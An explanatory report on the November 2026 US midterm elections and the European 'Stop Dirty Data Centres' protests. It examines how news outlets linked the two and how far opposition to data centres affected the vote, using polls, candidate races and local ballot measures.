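# The US midterm elections and the European protests against data centres, November 2026

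## What happened in the United States and Europe in early November 2026?

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted in midterm elections after a campaign in which data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind artificial intelligence (AI), were a prominent issue. On 6 and 7 November, Stop Dirty Data Centres, a coalition of more than 100 groups, held protests against the data centre industry in cities across Europe. Several news outlets presented these protests as following the American wave of opposition. Unlike the national election, the protests were local gatherings, most of them small.

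### Data centres and the complaints about them

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run online services, including AI models. Some technology companies own their data centres, while others rent from colocation providers, which supply the space, power and cooling for servers that customers bring themselves. A data centre's size is usually measured by how much electricity it can draw. A large or hyperscale data centre is the size that the biggest technology companies need, often tens or hundreds of megawatts.

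AI is the main reason so many data centres are being built. Training a model means running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months, and serving hundreds of millions of users requires additional chips. The chips turn nearly all the power they draw into heat, so operators look for sites with a strong grid connection and some means of cooling, often water. Turki (2026), in *Days of Action against data centers*, an article for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, cites the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that the world will spend €6.25 trillion on data centres by 2030.

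The research firm BloombergNEF puts the European Union's data centre capacity at about 9 gigawatts, which Turki says is less than a quarter of the American total. In April 2025 the European Commission set a goal of at least tripling EU capacity within five to seven years (Turki 2026, *London, Paris, Berlin*). It has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. According to Turki (2026), in *Too Fast, Too Big*, the act would create zones where permitting is limited to 12 months and data centres get faster environmental assessments. The proposal was still under discussion in the week of the protests. It worries campaigners because residents can most easily intervene during the planning process.

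The website of Stop Dirty Data Centres has a long list of residents' objections. It starts with harm to the neighbours, such as noise and the loss of green space and drinking water, followed by rising electricity bills and new homes left empty or unbuilt because a data centre has taken the available grid connection. Further down are complaints about AI itself and its uses, including surveillance, warfare and the replacement of workers.

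Campaigners give the most figures for these complaints in Ireland. Data centres use 23% of the country's electricity and directly employ only 3,300 people, according to Friends of the Earth's *Join our protest for a data centre moratorium* (2026). Conlon's *Thousands march in Dublin calling for a moratorium on data centres* (2026) reports an estimate that growth in data centres added €715 million to Irish households' electricity costs from 2015 to 2023. Two campaign groups, Friends of the Earth Ireland and Beyond Fossil Fuels, commissioned that research. Across roughly 1.8 million households, the increase comes to about €400 each over nine years, or some €44 a year.

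In June the Irish government published its own figures in a study commissioned for €100,000. The study credited data centres with €22 billion of economic growth since 2010, 17,000 new jobs and €2.8 billion in tax (Czinkóczi, 2026, *Írországban és Finnországban is tüntettek az adatközpontok elszaporodása ellen*, on the Hungarian news site 444). The two job figures may both be right if the larger one includes construction workers and suppliers.

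### The American vote

Midterm elections fall halfway through a US president's four-year term. Voters choose the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state and local officials. On 3 November the Democrats took Congress from President Donald Trump's Republicans. *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (Corder and Naishadham, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a wave of Democrats who had promised to clamp down on data centres.

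In July the American movement against data centres held around 140 protests in 42 states, according to Turki. Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, estimates that local groups have blocked or delayed projects worth more than $300 billion since the start of 2025. The technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars supporting Republican campaigns. Turki writes that the pushback contributed to heavy Republican losses. That may be true, but the election result alone doesn't show why people voted as they did.

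### The coalition and its demand

Stop Dirty Data Centres called its protests "days of action", meaning dates on which separate local groups hold their own events under one name and one demand. The coalition supplied the dates, a slogan in 14 languages and dialects (including Breton and Welsh), campaign materials and an online form for registering events. Local groups decided how to protest. The call to protest was online by 26 October, before the US midterm elections.

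The supporters include Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace and Foxglove, a London group that campaigns on technology, according to InternetUA's *Активісти по всій Європі готуються до дводенних акцій протесту проти дата-центрів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a preview in The Guardian. The coalition's own list also includes the Brussels lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, the Irish conservation charity An Taisce, the computing branch of a Spanish trade union, and residents' groups formed around a single site, such as Ban Data Centres in Epping Forest. The coordinator is Owen Espley.

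The coalition is asking for an immediate moratorium on large data centres in Europe. A moratorium is an official halt to permits or construction, for a set time or until conditions are met. Singapore, for example, stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and started again in 2022, with conditions that let it choose among projects. The coalition wants moratoria at local, national and European level, to last until the public has decided democratically what data centres are needed for. That end point is much less definite than a date or a technical standard, and it is hard to say who would declare it reached.

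The groups share the same wording but want somewhat different things. Marchers in Dublin called for a halt to all new data centres until their environmental and social effects are properly assessed, and Friends of the Earth Ireland also wants firm limits on the growth of existing ones. Finnish protesters asked for an indefinite suspension of construction, Czinkóczi reports. Some organisers see no case for building more. Max Schulze, who directs the Dutch digital rights group Leitmotiv, told Turki that customers use only 35% of existing capacity in Germany and about 30% in the Netherlands. A pause appeals both to people who want better rules and to people who want no more data centres, which probably helps explain why so many groups signed up to it.

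### Friday 6 November

The biggest confrontation was in Amsterdam, where protesters broke into a building site in Westpoort, the port district. The developer Pure DC is building a campus there for Microsoft. Some protesters climbed a crane and the roof and set off flares, and others clashed with police, who used pepper spray. By late afternoon officers were escorting people off the site. Corder and Naishadham write that Dutch police said that evening that they had detained 150 to 200 people on suspicion of trespassing. Turki, citing the German news agency dpa, reports up to 200 arrests and adds that the activists are accused of theft and damage to property.

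Microsoft replied that it understood the strength of feeling about the project and respected people's right to express it peacefully, but that it did "not condone any actions that are unlawful".

Accounts differ on who occupied the Microsoft site in Amsterdam. The climate and justice group Geef Tegengas ("Push Back") organised the action, and Extinction Rebellion joined it. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*, attributes the occupation to pro-Palestinian activists, who object to Microsoft selling cloud services and software to the Israeli military. Turki places members of Geef Tegengas on the roof, and a spokesman for the group, Nathan Timmer, told the local broadcaster AT5 that the protesters were occupying the site to stop construction. Most likely both climate and pro-Palestinian activists were inside. This matters a little for interpreting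 the protest, because some of those detained may have come about Gaza more than about electricity. Timmer himself connected the two causes, speaking of both "AI slop" and AI warfare.

The site was an obvious target. It is a €1 billion project with a capacity of 78 megawatts, and Microsoft has leased all of it. The Netherlands banned hyperscale data centres in 2022, and critics say the developer gets round the ban by treating the campus on paper as three smaller ones, according to Gore-Langton. Estimates of its electricity use differ. Gore-Langton cites the newspaper NRC as saying it will use as much as the whole of Amsterdam, while Geef Tegengas compares it with the city's households only. Running at 78 megawatts all year, the campus would use about 680 gigawatt-hours, enough for more than a quarter of a million Dutch homes, so the comparison with households looks much more accurate. Geef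 Tegengas also says the project will delay the construction of 30,000 homes.

Berlin's rally the same afternoon was much smaller. Corder and Naishadham counted a dozen people outside two data centre campuses in the southern district of Mariendorf. The organisers called it the first protest in the city against data centres and AI. Two foreign-based colocation providers, NTT Data and Virtus, run the campuses on the grounds of a former gas plant, and the finished sites will have more than 100 megawatts of computing capacity. The protesters had timed the rally for a public open day, but the operator cancelled the visit for security reasons, according to their spokeswoman, Caro Weber of the group Interventionistische Linke. Her main complaint was secrecy, and she told Turki that nobody outside knows whether the machines make deepfakes or run weapons, and that the public has no say in it. One passer-by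 had not known there was a data centre there.

About 100 people also protested outside the Polish parliament in Warsaw. For three other places on the programme the record is thin:

- London: the plans included an event around Brick Lane, in the east of the city, where residents oppose a proposed data centre. Turki wrote on Friday evening that activists in London had taken to the streets, without saying where or how many.
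- Vienna: Turki names the city in the same sentence and gives no details.
- Denmark: the plans included a demonstration at a Microsoft data centre. Czinkóczi, listing the smaller protests on Saturday evening, does not mention it, and it remains unconfirmed.

Plans are a poor guide to what happened. According to InternetUA, for example, the Guardian's preview had announced an "educational action" near a data centre site in Amsterdam. If that was the same event, it did not go as announced.

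### Saturday 7 November

Dublin had the largest crowd of the two days. Around 2,000 people marched through the city centre in what The Irish Times' *‘They are tearing communities apart’* (2026) calls Ireland's first national protest against data centres. That figure is widely reported, but it is unclear how many people arrived at it independently. Bloomberg's *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026) credits it to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Friends of the Earth Ireland, which helped to organise the march, gave the same figure in a statement printed in the Westmeath Examiner's *March in Dublin to demand immediate moratorium on new data centres* (2026), and Conlon follows that statement almost word for word.

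Protesters at the march repeatedly raised the issue of electricity bills. Rosi Leonard, who leads the data centre campaign at Friends of the Earth Ireland, said that households struggling with their electricity costs should not be paying for the industry's growing demand for power. According to Czinkóczi, protesters also objected that an existing rule, which requires new data centres to meet 80% of their electricity needs from renewable sources, was too weak.

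Bloomberg reports that about 1,300 people demonstrated in Helsinki and others in several smaller Finnish towns. The youth conservation league Luontoliitto said the protesters were worried that companies were announcing new projects too fast for regulation to keep up. Czinkóczi also lists small protests in central Bristol and on Zagreb's main square.

More than 130 people attended Berlin's second event, a conference titled "Connect the resistance – stop data centers!" and convened by the environmental group Grüne Liga and an initiative called Nodes of Resistance. Groups that use blockades and sabotage exchanged experiences with groups that work through local council meetings. Not everyone there wanted to stop construction. Nikolas Becker of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German society for computer science, told Turki that Europe needs data centres to keep control of its own technology,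 but should first decide what it wants AI for.

### How large were the protests?

Writers give several totals for the days of action. The Irish Times' *‘All the benefit is for Big Tech’* (2026), a preview, gives the largest, almost 100 protests in 16 countries. Most of the totals describe the coalition or its plans, and only one counts what took place.

| Count | What it measures | Source and date |
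|---|---|---|
| More than 100 groups | Organisations in the coalition | Turki, 4 November |
| At least nine capitals | Capital cities with planned actions | Turki, 4 November |
| 15 countries | Countries where groups said they would take part | Corder and Naishadham, 6 November, from the organisers |
| Almost 100 protests, 16 countries | The programme as it stood on the eve of the Dublin march | The Irish Times, 6 November |
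| A dozen actions | Actions held in European cities | Turki, 10 November |

The events described above took place in eight countries and number ten, plus those in the smaller Finnish towns. That is fairly close to the figure of a dozen but far below almost 100, although national newspapers could easily have missed a stall or a meeting in a village hall. The available crowd figures add up to about 4,000 people, well over three quarters of them in Dublin and Helsinki.

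### Timeline

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November | Americans vote in the midterm elections; the Democrats take Congress. |
| 4 November | Turki reports the European plans, with actions in at least nine capitals. |
| 6 November | Protesters occupy the Microsoft site in Amsterdam and police detain 150 to 200. Smaller protests take place in Berlin-Mariendorf and Warsaw, and by Turki's account in London and Vienna. |
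| 7 November | About 2,000 people march in Dublin and about 1,300 gather in Helsinki. More than 130 attend the Berlin conference. |
| 10 November | Turki looks back on the weekend and counts a dozen actions. |

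## How did news outlets connect the American vote with the European protests?

Journalists linked the midterms to the days of action with claims that varied widely in strength. The weakest was that the protests came after the vote, which is true but explains nothing. A stronger claim was that both belonged to a single wave of opposition, and an even stronger one was that Americans encouraged Europeans. No outlet made the strongest claim, that the vote caused the protests, in a headline or summary, although someone skimming the headlines could easily come away believing it.

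Much of the same coverage also said that anger about data centres helped decide the American election. That could be true without any effect on Europe, and Europeans could have been encouraged by the claim even if it was false.

### Order in time

Corder and Naishadham made the connection most plainly, writing for the Associated Press that the demonstrations "come days after the U.S. midterm elections". The sentence is in the eighth paragraph of their report, after the Amsterdam break-in, the arrests and Microsoft's reply. For an explanation they went to Owen Espley, the coalition's coordinator, who described a gulf between elected leaders who have bought into the hype about AI and the public, who have not.

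Many outlets republished this report, and their editors gave the election very different weight in their summaries. The Singapore broadcaster CNA used the sentence about the midterms as the page summary for *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam* (2026). The Canadian channel BNN Bloomberg ran the same text as Associated Press' *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam* (2026), with a summary about the crane and the flares. The Korea Times ran Corder and Naishadham's text under a longer summary that did not mention the election.

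Broadband Breakfast, an American trade site, ran Corder and Naishadham's report under a changed headline. The original described Europe's backlash as spreading, but the site's version used the words "as European Backlash Begins". The change is wrong on the report's own evidence, which includes a demonstration in Milan on 10 October, more than three weeks before the American vote, with over 1,000 people and representatives of around 40 local committees.

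DatacenterDynamics (DCD), a trade publication for the data centre industry, wrote more ambiguously that the days of action "follow anti-data center midterms in the US", in the subtitle of *Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe*. "Follow" can mean that the protests came after the midterms or that they resulted from them. The first meaning seems more likely, since DCD was announcing an event that had not happened yet and did not mention America in the headline.

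DCD's phrase "anti-data center midterms" is bolder, because it presents the meaning of a national election as settled. DCD had some basis for it, having reported on 4 November that places across the US had voted in local moratoria, limits and restrictions on data centres. These local votes are better evidence of public opinion on data centres than votes for Congress, which depend on many issues.

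### One wave

The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita was the only outlet to mention the American election in a headline about the European protests. The social media headline for Michał Duszczyk's article is *Bunt przeciw centrom danych wpłynął na wybory w USA* (2026) ("The revolt against data centres influenced the elections in the US"). The headline on the page itself has "AI" in place of "data centres". Both versions state the influence as a fact and add that Poles are also protesting.

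Duszczyk is more careful in the opening line, writing that the wave of protests "may have" had a significant influence on the American result and "may" reach Poland. The title in the browser tab omits the second "may" and describes the wave from the US as arriving outside the Sejm, the lower house of the Polish parliament. Rzeczpospolita published the article online at 5 a.m. on 6 November, 11 hours before the Warsaw protest was due to start, so "may" was the right word. Editors often write a newspaper's headlines, which might explain the mismatch.

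Most of Duszczyk's evidence is about America. He writes that on 20 October thousands of people at more than 50 places, including university campuses, demanded a freeze on AI development. Two weeks later, he writes, "the same movement" showed its political strength when candidates backed by opponents of AI won. He names Abdul El-Sayed and Will Lawrence in Michigan, and Melat Kiros and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. He also cites an NBC exit poll and writes that experts firmly believe the issue was among the factors that could have decided the election.

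He first cites campaigners from the Irreplaceable Action Fund, which opposes the uncontrolled development of AI. One of them, Phil Aroneanu, a climate activist and co-founder of 350.org, called the elections an earthquake for AI politics. These campaigners know the movement well, but they also have an interest in taking credit for the result. The claim that this is "the same movement" also needs more support, because a student who wants AI development frozen and a homeowner who objects to the building next door can vote for the same candidate without having much else in common.

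Duszczyk says less about how the movement would spread from the US to Europe. He writes that the American example shows politicians cannot marginalise it, which is a lesson for Polish politicians more than a reason for anyone to protest. He traces the Warsaw demonstration to residents of Piaseczno, a nearby town, who object to a data centre close to their homes.

Euronews also described a single backlash, moving from America to Europe. The headline of *Protesters across Europe to call for freeze on energy-hungry data centres* (2026), a preview by Jonathan Benton from 5 November, doesn't mention America, but the summary reads, "After US midterms, European campaigners bring the data centre backlash to Europe." The word "bring" implies that the backlash wasn't already in Europe, which is hard to reconcile with the Milan demonstration or the Dutch ban on hyperscale data centres in 2022. This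 may just be loose wording in a line that had to be short.

Almost exactly 24 hours later, Euronews published a second data centre story, this time about the US. The Polish edition is Pascale Davies's *Sprzeciw wobec centrów danych po wyborach uderza w Big Tech* (2026) ("Opposition to data centres hits Big Tech after the elections"). According to its summary, OpenAI had begun a public relations offensive and shares in chip companies had fallen sharply around the world. Other language editions seem to have made a stronger claim about the vote, since the French, Spanish and Turkish web addresses all contain words to the effect that the backlash helped the Democrats. Anyone who read Benton's story on Thursday and Davies's on Friday could have connected the two without either reporter arguing for a link.

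The Guardian and Bloomberg placed the American and European events side by side. InternetUA's summary of the Guardian's 5 November preview includes one sentence that counts opponents of data centres among the biggest Democratic winners. The sentence comes between the list of planned protests and a paragraph on the environment, and is not explicitly linked to either. But InternetUA took its summary from another Ukrainian outlet, so a linking phrase could have been lost.

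Bloomberg's headline of 8 November describes the backlash as spreading "Across Europe" and doesn't suggest that it came from America. Its photograph shows demonstrators at a Microsoft data centre near Køge on 7 November, so the planned Danish protest did take place. According to InternetUA's summary of the report, opposition is "also" growing in the US, where data centres were a key factor in the midterms. Bloomberg gives a local reason for the worsening mood in Finland, where Google's builders had felled forest, stripped the topsoil and laid roads at one site before the environmental assessment was complete.

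"Wave" can mean that protest spreads from one place to another because people copy what they see, or that it breaks out in many places because they face the same problem. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are building on both continents, and their data centres need land, power and cooling everywhere, so residents of Dublin and Michigan could make the same complaints without having heard of each other. Duszczyk and Benton's wording suggests spread, while Bloomberg's account fits a shared problem at least as well. None of them offers evidence to show which explanation is right.

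### Encouragement and cause

The best evidence of encouragement in this coverage comes from Berlin. *Activists Across Europe Challenge Data Center Rush* (Turki, 2026) quotes Caro Weber, the spokeswoman for the Mariendorf rally, calling the rally "the beginning of a wider movement, like the one we saw in the US". Weber clearly hoped to match the Americans, but she compared movements and did not mention the election. The American movement had been highly visible since its July protests, so her remark would have made just as much sense if the Republicans had kept Congress.

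Turki mentions the Republican losses near the end of that article, after a longer passage on the European Commission's plan to speed up permits. The follow-up four days later, *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (Turki, 2026), has one sentence on the midterms, which is about the campaigns and not the result. In the next sentence, Turki writes that many European groups see the issue of data centres as an opportunity to strengthen their cause against the AI industry. Turki doesn't report any of those groups saying that the American result encouraged them, though it may well have encouraged some.

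*Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story on the South African news site eNCA, reports that several hundred activists occupied the Amsterdam site in response to a call for two days of protest across Europe. The call came from Stop Dirty Data Centres.

| Coverage | Where the midterms appear | Link with the protests | Evidence for the link |
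|---|---|---|---|
| DCD, before the protests | Subtitle | Order in time | The dates |
| Euronews, 5 November | Summary | One backlash, brought to Europe | None in the summary |
| The Guardian, 5 November, as summarised by InternetUA | One sentence | None stated | None |
| Rzeczpospolita, 6 November | Headline, opening line and text | One wave, which may reach Poland | Mostly American votes and protests |
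| Corder and Naishadham, 6 November | Eighth paragraph | Order in time | The dates |
| Turki, 6 November | Near the end | A comparison between movements | One quotation from a Berlin organiser |
| Bloomberg, 8 November, as summarised by InternetUA | Near the end | Parallel growth | Events on both continents |
| Turki, 10 November | One sentence | A shared issue | None |

### Coverage that left the midterms out

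Some journalists did not use the American election to introduce or explain the protests. The earliest example is Turki (2026), *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend*, which was written on the evening after the vote but did not mention it. It cites America as proof that local opposition can block or delay projects, in a passage that also covers Singapore's moratorium and protests in Chile and India. Turki gives the EU's expansion plans and residents' worries about them as the background to the protests.

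Two other stories, both from 6 November, did not mention the midterms in the headline or summary. Sterling's (2026) report in the Irish Examiner, *Activists breach Microsoft data centre construction site as protests spread in Europe*, led with the Amsterdam break-in. The headline of Hale's (2026) article for the technology site TechRadar, *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition*, used the verb "follow", as DCD did, but linked the protests to growing opposition in general.

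Benton returned to the subject for Euronews on 30 November. The summary of *Boom centrów danych wywołuje coraz większy sprzeciw mieszkańców* ("Data centre boom provokes growing opposition from residents", 2026) lists the fears of people from Ireland to Finland, including energy use, waste and pollution. Neither the title nor the summary mentions America. By then the election was almost four weeks old and would have done little to make a European story feel current. Two stories by one reporter are thin evidence, but they suggest that the line about the midterms on 5 November was there more for its timeliness than as an explanation.

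### Three meanings of "spur"

The American vote could have "spurred" the European protests by giving people a reason to hold them, by bringing more people to them, or by drawing press attention to them. Each of these effects would leave different evidence.

Stop Dirty Data Centres announced its protest dates before the election on 3 November, so the result cannot explain why it called the protests. The election date was already public, however, and the organisers could have deliberately chosen the first weekend after it. Only their planning records, or interviews with the people who chose the dates, would show whether they did.

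The coalition's online form for registering events might show whether sign-ups jumped after the vote on 3 November. Interviews with marchers, particularly those who decided to come in the last few days, could also help establish whether the vote brought in more people. Turki counted more than 100 groups on 4 November and gave the same figure on 10 November. That is no sign of a surge, but the figure is too imprecise to rule out a small increase, and a group that had signed up in October could still have drawn a bigger crowd because of the American news.

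Press attention is the easiest of the three to check. The Milan demonstration is a good comparison because it was about as large as the one in Helsinki but took place before the vote. If newspapers outside Italy mostly ignored it, something had raised their interest by November. The midterms could have done that, but so could the simultaneous protests in many countries or the break-in at a Microsoft site.

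Before the occupation in Amsterdam, DCD, Euronews and Rzeczpospolita all mentioned the American vote in a headline, subtitle or summary. Afterwards, most reporters led with the occupation or the crowds and mentioned the midterms further down. Judging partly from this timing, the vote probably helped the protests get noticed in advance, but it mattered less to the coverage once people had climbed a crane in Amsterdam.

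## Did opposition to data centres change the result of the midterm elections?

### The movement before the vote

By the summer of 2026, the American campaign against data centres was far bigger than the European one. Turki counts about 140 protests in July. That month, *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026) reported that more than 500 organisations from 47 states had joined the Stop Data Centers Coalition, about five times as many as Stop Dirty Data Centres had in November. The paper's figures come from inside the movement, as Eubanks runs the Climate Emergency Fund, which has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI.

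Campaigners had also started to win over governments. Rogers and colleagues report that the New York State Assembly passed a bill that could become the country's first statewide moratorium, and that Seattle adopted a moratorium after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails. The rallies that Rzeczpospolita describes, held in more than 50 places on 20 October, were about AI development as a whole.

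Opinion polls are a better guide to how widely Americans shared the objection than counts of groups and rallies, which don't show how many people took part. An organisation can be a national charity or a dozen neighbours with a mailing list. In a Gallup poll that Rogers and colleagues cite, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48% of them strongly, while only 53% opposed living near a nuclear power plant. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts got a similar result in August from a representative sample of 1,000 adults. They report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that opposition was 65% overall, 76% among Democrats, 67% among independents and 52% among Republicans.

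In *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*, an Associated Press report, Levy (2026) wrote that by 27 August opposition to data centres had "transformed the midterm election landscape" and brought Trump to the industry's defence. However, an issue can change a campaign more easily than it can change the result. When most people in both parties dislike something, candidates on both sides can oppose it, and voters then have less reason to choose one over the other because of it.

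### How many seats would the issue have had to decide?

By 6 November the Democrats had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, with some votes still uncounted. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, calls the result the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century.

A House majority is 218 seats, and the Democrats won 259. Opposition to data centres therefore changed control of the House only if they would have won at least 42 fewer seats without it. In the Senate, the threshold is four seats. The Democrats have 54 and need 51, because the Republican vice president breaks ties.

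The issue could have decided individual races, including races for governor, even if it met neither threshold. This claim is weaker than Duszczyk's headline in Rzeczpospolita, that the revolt influenced "the elections", but easier to defend.

### What voters told the exit polls

Rzeczpospolita reports that AI and data centres were a key issue for 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll, a survey of people who had just voted. The share was 64% among Democratic voters and 34% among Republican voters.

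These three numbers don't fit together as described. If everyone was in one of the two groups, and *d* is the Democrats' share of voters, then

64*d* + 34(1 − *d*) = 56

so *d* = (56 − 34) / (64 − 34), or about 73%. The Democrats had a very good night, but they didn't win almost three quarters of the vote.

Independents don't easily explain the figures either. If voters were grouped by the party they identify with, and independents were no more concerned than Democrats, Republicans could make up at most 27% of voters. In recent exit polls they have made up about a third. For the average to reach 56% with that many Republicans, independents would have to be more concerned than Democrats, which seems unlikely because the Massachusetts researchers found independents less opposed to data centres than Democrats were.

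A more likely explanation is that the newspaper read the table the wrong way round. The figures 64 and 34 add up to 98, as they would if they showed how a single group split its vote, with 2% going to other candidates. In that case, 56% of voters called the issue important, and of those, 64% voted Democratic and 34% Republican. The sum doesn't prove this, but NBC's own table would show whether it is right.

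The two readings imply different levels of concern among Republicans. For illustration, if the Democrats won the national vote by 54% to 44%, the second reading would mean that about 66% of Democratic voters and 43% of Republican voters called the issue important. The gap between the parties would be smaller than the one Rzeczpospolita reports, and many more Republicans would share the concern.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that most voters called AI data centres "either crucial or a major factor" in their vote, so the 56% probably combines two answers, one much stronger than the other. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but adds that they were not the most crucial issue. The two networks have pooled their exit polling in past elections, so these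 may be the same interviews reported twice.

Other polls suggest the issue hardly mattered to voters. In an October NBC poll reported by Reason, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, and AI came last, at 1%. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave this result at a Newsweek event, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

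| Poll | What voters were asked | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI data centres were crucial or a major factor in their vote | 56% | Rzeczpospolita; wording from Reason |
| NBC poll, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres | Reason |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI | Mills |

These results are compatible because the questions are different. Voters who rate issues one at a time can call prices, health care, the president and data centres all major factors, but voters who have to pick one will usually pick something other than data centres. An issue therefore tends to look more important when voters rate it separately than when they have to choose only one.

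Neither kind shows whether anyone voted differently. A lifelong Democrat who hates a nearby data centre may sincerely call it a major factor in their vote but would have voted Democratic anyway, and the same can be true of a Republican. The issue can change the result only if it leads people to switch parties, to vote when they would have stayed at home, or to stay at home when they would have voted.

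CBS News found that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. Most self-identified Republicans were also opposed, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. This is good evidence that party loyalty usually outweighed the issue, though it doesn't rule out a few percent of Republicans changing sides, which is often enough to decide a close race.

The low figures can give a rough idea of the scale. A voter who switches parties changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If all of Cygnal's 1% had switched from Republican to Democrat because of AI, the margin would have moved by two points. The same switch by the 3% in the NBC poll would have moved it by six. The true effect among these voters must have been smaller, because many of them were surely Democrats already. But an issue can sway a wavering voter without being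 their main concern, so these figures aren't a strict upper limit for the whole electorate.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Hart Research found Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. It conducted the poll for Climate Power, a campaign group with an interest in the finding. Such an advantage usually means that more people prefer the party's approach to the issue. That could help the party, but voters often prefer one party on an issue and choose the other for Congress.

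### The candidates

Rzeczpospolita reports that opponents of AI backed four winning candidates, but their victories are weak evidence that opposition to data centres changed the result, mostly because of where the candidates stood for election.

- **Abdul El-Sayed** won a Senate seat in Michigan that the Democrats already held. Trump had carried the state narrowly in 2024.
- **Will Lawrence** stood in Michigan's 7th district, around Lansing, which a Republican had won in 2024 by less than four points.
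- **Melat Kiros** stood in Denver, one of the safest Democratic seats in the country. Her real contest was the Democratic primary.
- **Manny Rutinel** stood in Colorado's 8th district, north of Denver, which a Republican had won in 2024 by less than one point.

Lawrence's and Rutinel's districts are the kind that change hands in almost any good year for the Democrats. Support from opponents of AI may have helped both candidates, but a national swing of a few points would have been enough to elect them without it.

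El-Sayed's victory also shows how easily one result can support several explanations. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), published in The Intercept, argues that the election was a defeat for data centres at every level of government. The same outlet's report on El-Sayed's win has a headline crediting his "Pro-Palestine Campaign". Both issues could have mattered, but a landslide has so many winners that a journalist who starts from one issue will find some who talked about it.

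Better evidence comes from Democrats who won difficult races after making data centres a large part of their campaigns. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat in Ohio from the Republican Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centre construction.

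In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico had called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projection by the campaign group Good Jobs First that the exemption will cost close to $3.3 billion. The new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had pressed her opponent, Greg Abbott, to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. Texans also elected their first Democratic agriculture commissioner in 40 years, who had promised to support communities fighting data centre projects.

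Democrats also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, and Mansoor writes that all three new governors had promised moratoria on new construction. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes all three states as "data center hot spots" where Republicans had long held the governorship. If the issue changed who governs anywhere, it was probably in one of these states. But a candidate's platform has dozens of items, and this evidence doesn't show which of them won the votes.

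Aronoff argues that data centres played a part in one House race, in New Jersey's 2nd district, where the Democrats won unexpectedly. That is better evidence than a win in Denver because the result was a surprise. But the Democrats had surprise wins in many places, so it would help to know how they did in similar districts where nobody was proposing a data centre.

However, Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to figures that Reason cites from a post on X. Shortly before the vote, campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly, and candidates had begun to move away from it.

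Reason explains this by saying that candidates everywhere had turned against data centres, so a Democrat could no longer stand out by opposing them. This fits what happened to two governors. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic campaigns, told the Newsweek event that Abbott in Texas and Josh Shapiro, a Democrat in Pennsylvania, had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Alternatively, Democrats in harder races may have been more willing to try an unusual message, in which case they would have done worse whatever they advertised. The figures are a reason to doubt that the message helped, but they don't show that it lost anyone votes.

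Even if opposition to data centres was the only reason El-Sayed, Brown and Talarico won their Senate races, the Democrats would have had 51 seats without it, which is still a majority. The issue would have had to decide at least one more Senate race to change control of either chamber.

### Local ballot measures

Voters in 41 places decided local ballot measures on data centres, which are proposals put directly to voters. The measures were spread over ten states, with 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Mills reports, citing the election site Ballotpedia, that the side opposed to development won 40 of the 41.

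The questions varied a good deal. Trapnell lists some of the Ohio results:

- Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.
- Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned data centres outright.

A 25-megawatt limit allows small data centres but not hyperscale ones. Illinois communities backed a moratorium or restrictions, or voted no on an advisory question about supporting development. One of the measures in Maine was a 180-day moratorium.

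Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. The Massachusetts researchers are therefore wrong to say in Talking Points Memo that voters approved limits in 40 of 41 cases. People often vote no on a ballot measure because they are unsure about it, so the 13 rejections are weaker evidence of hostility to data centres than the 27 approvals.

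Opponents' only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments. Some people may therefore have voted against it for reasons unrelated to data centres.

Other counts differ. The day after the election, Reason counted two defeats. In *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, written for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) count 47 measures. They say in one place that all but one passed, with eight still being counted, and in another that 44 passed. Some of the disagreement must come from unfinished counts.

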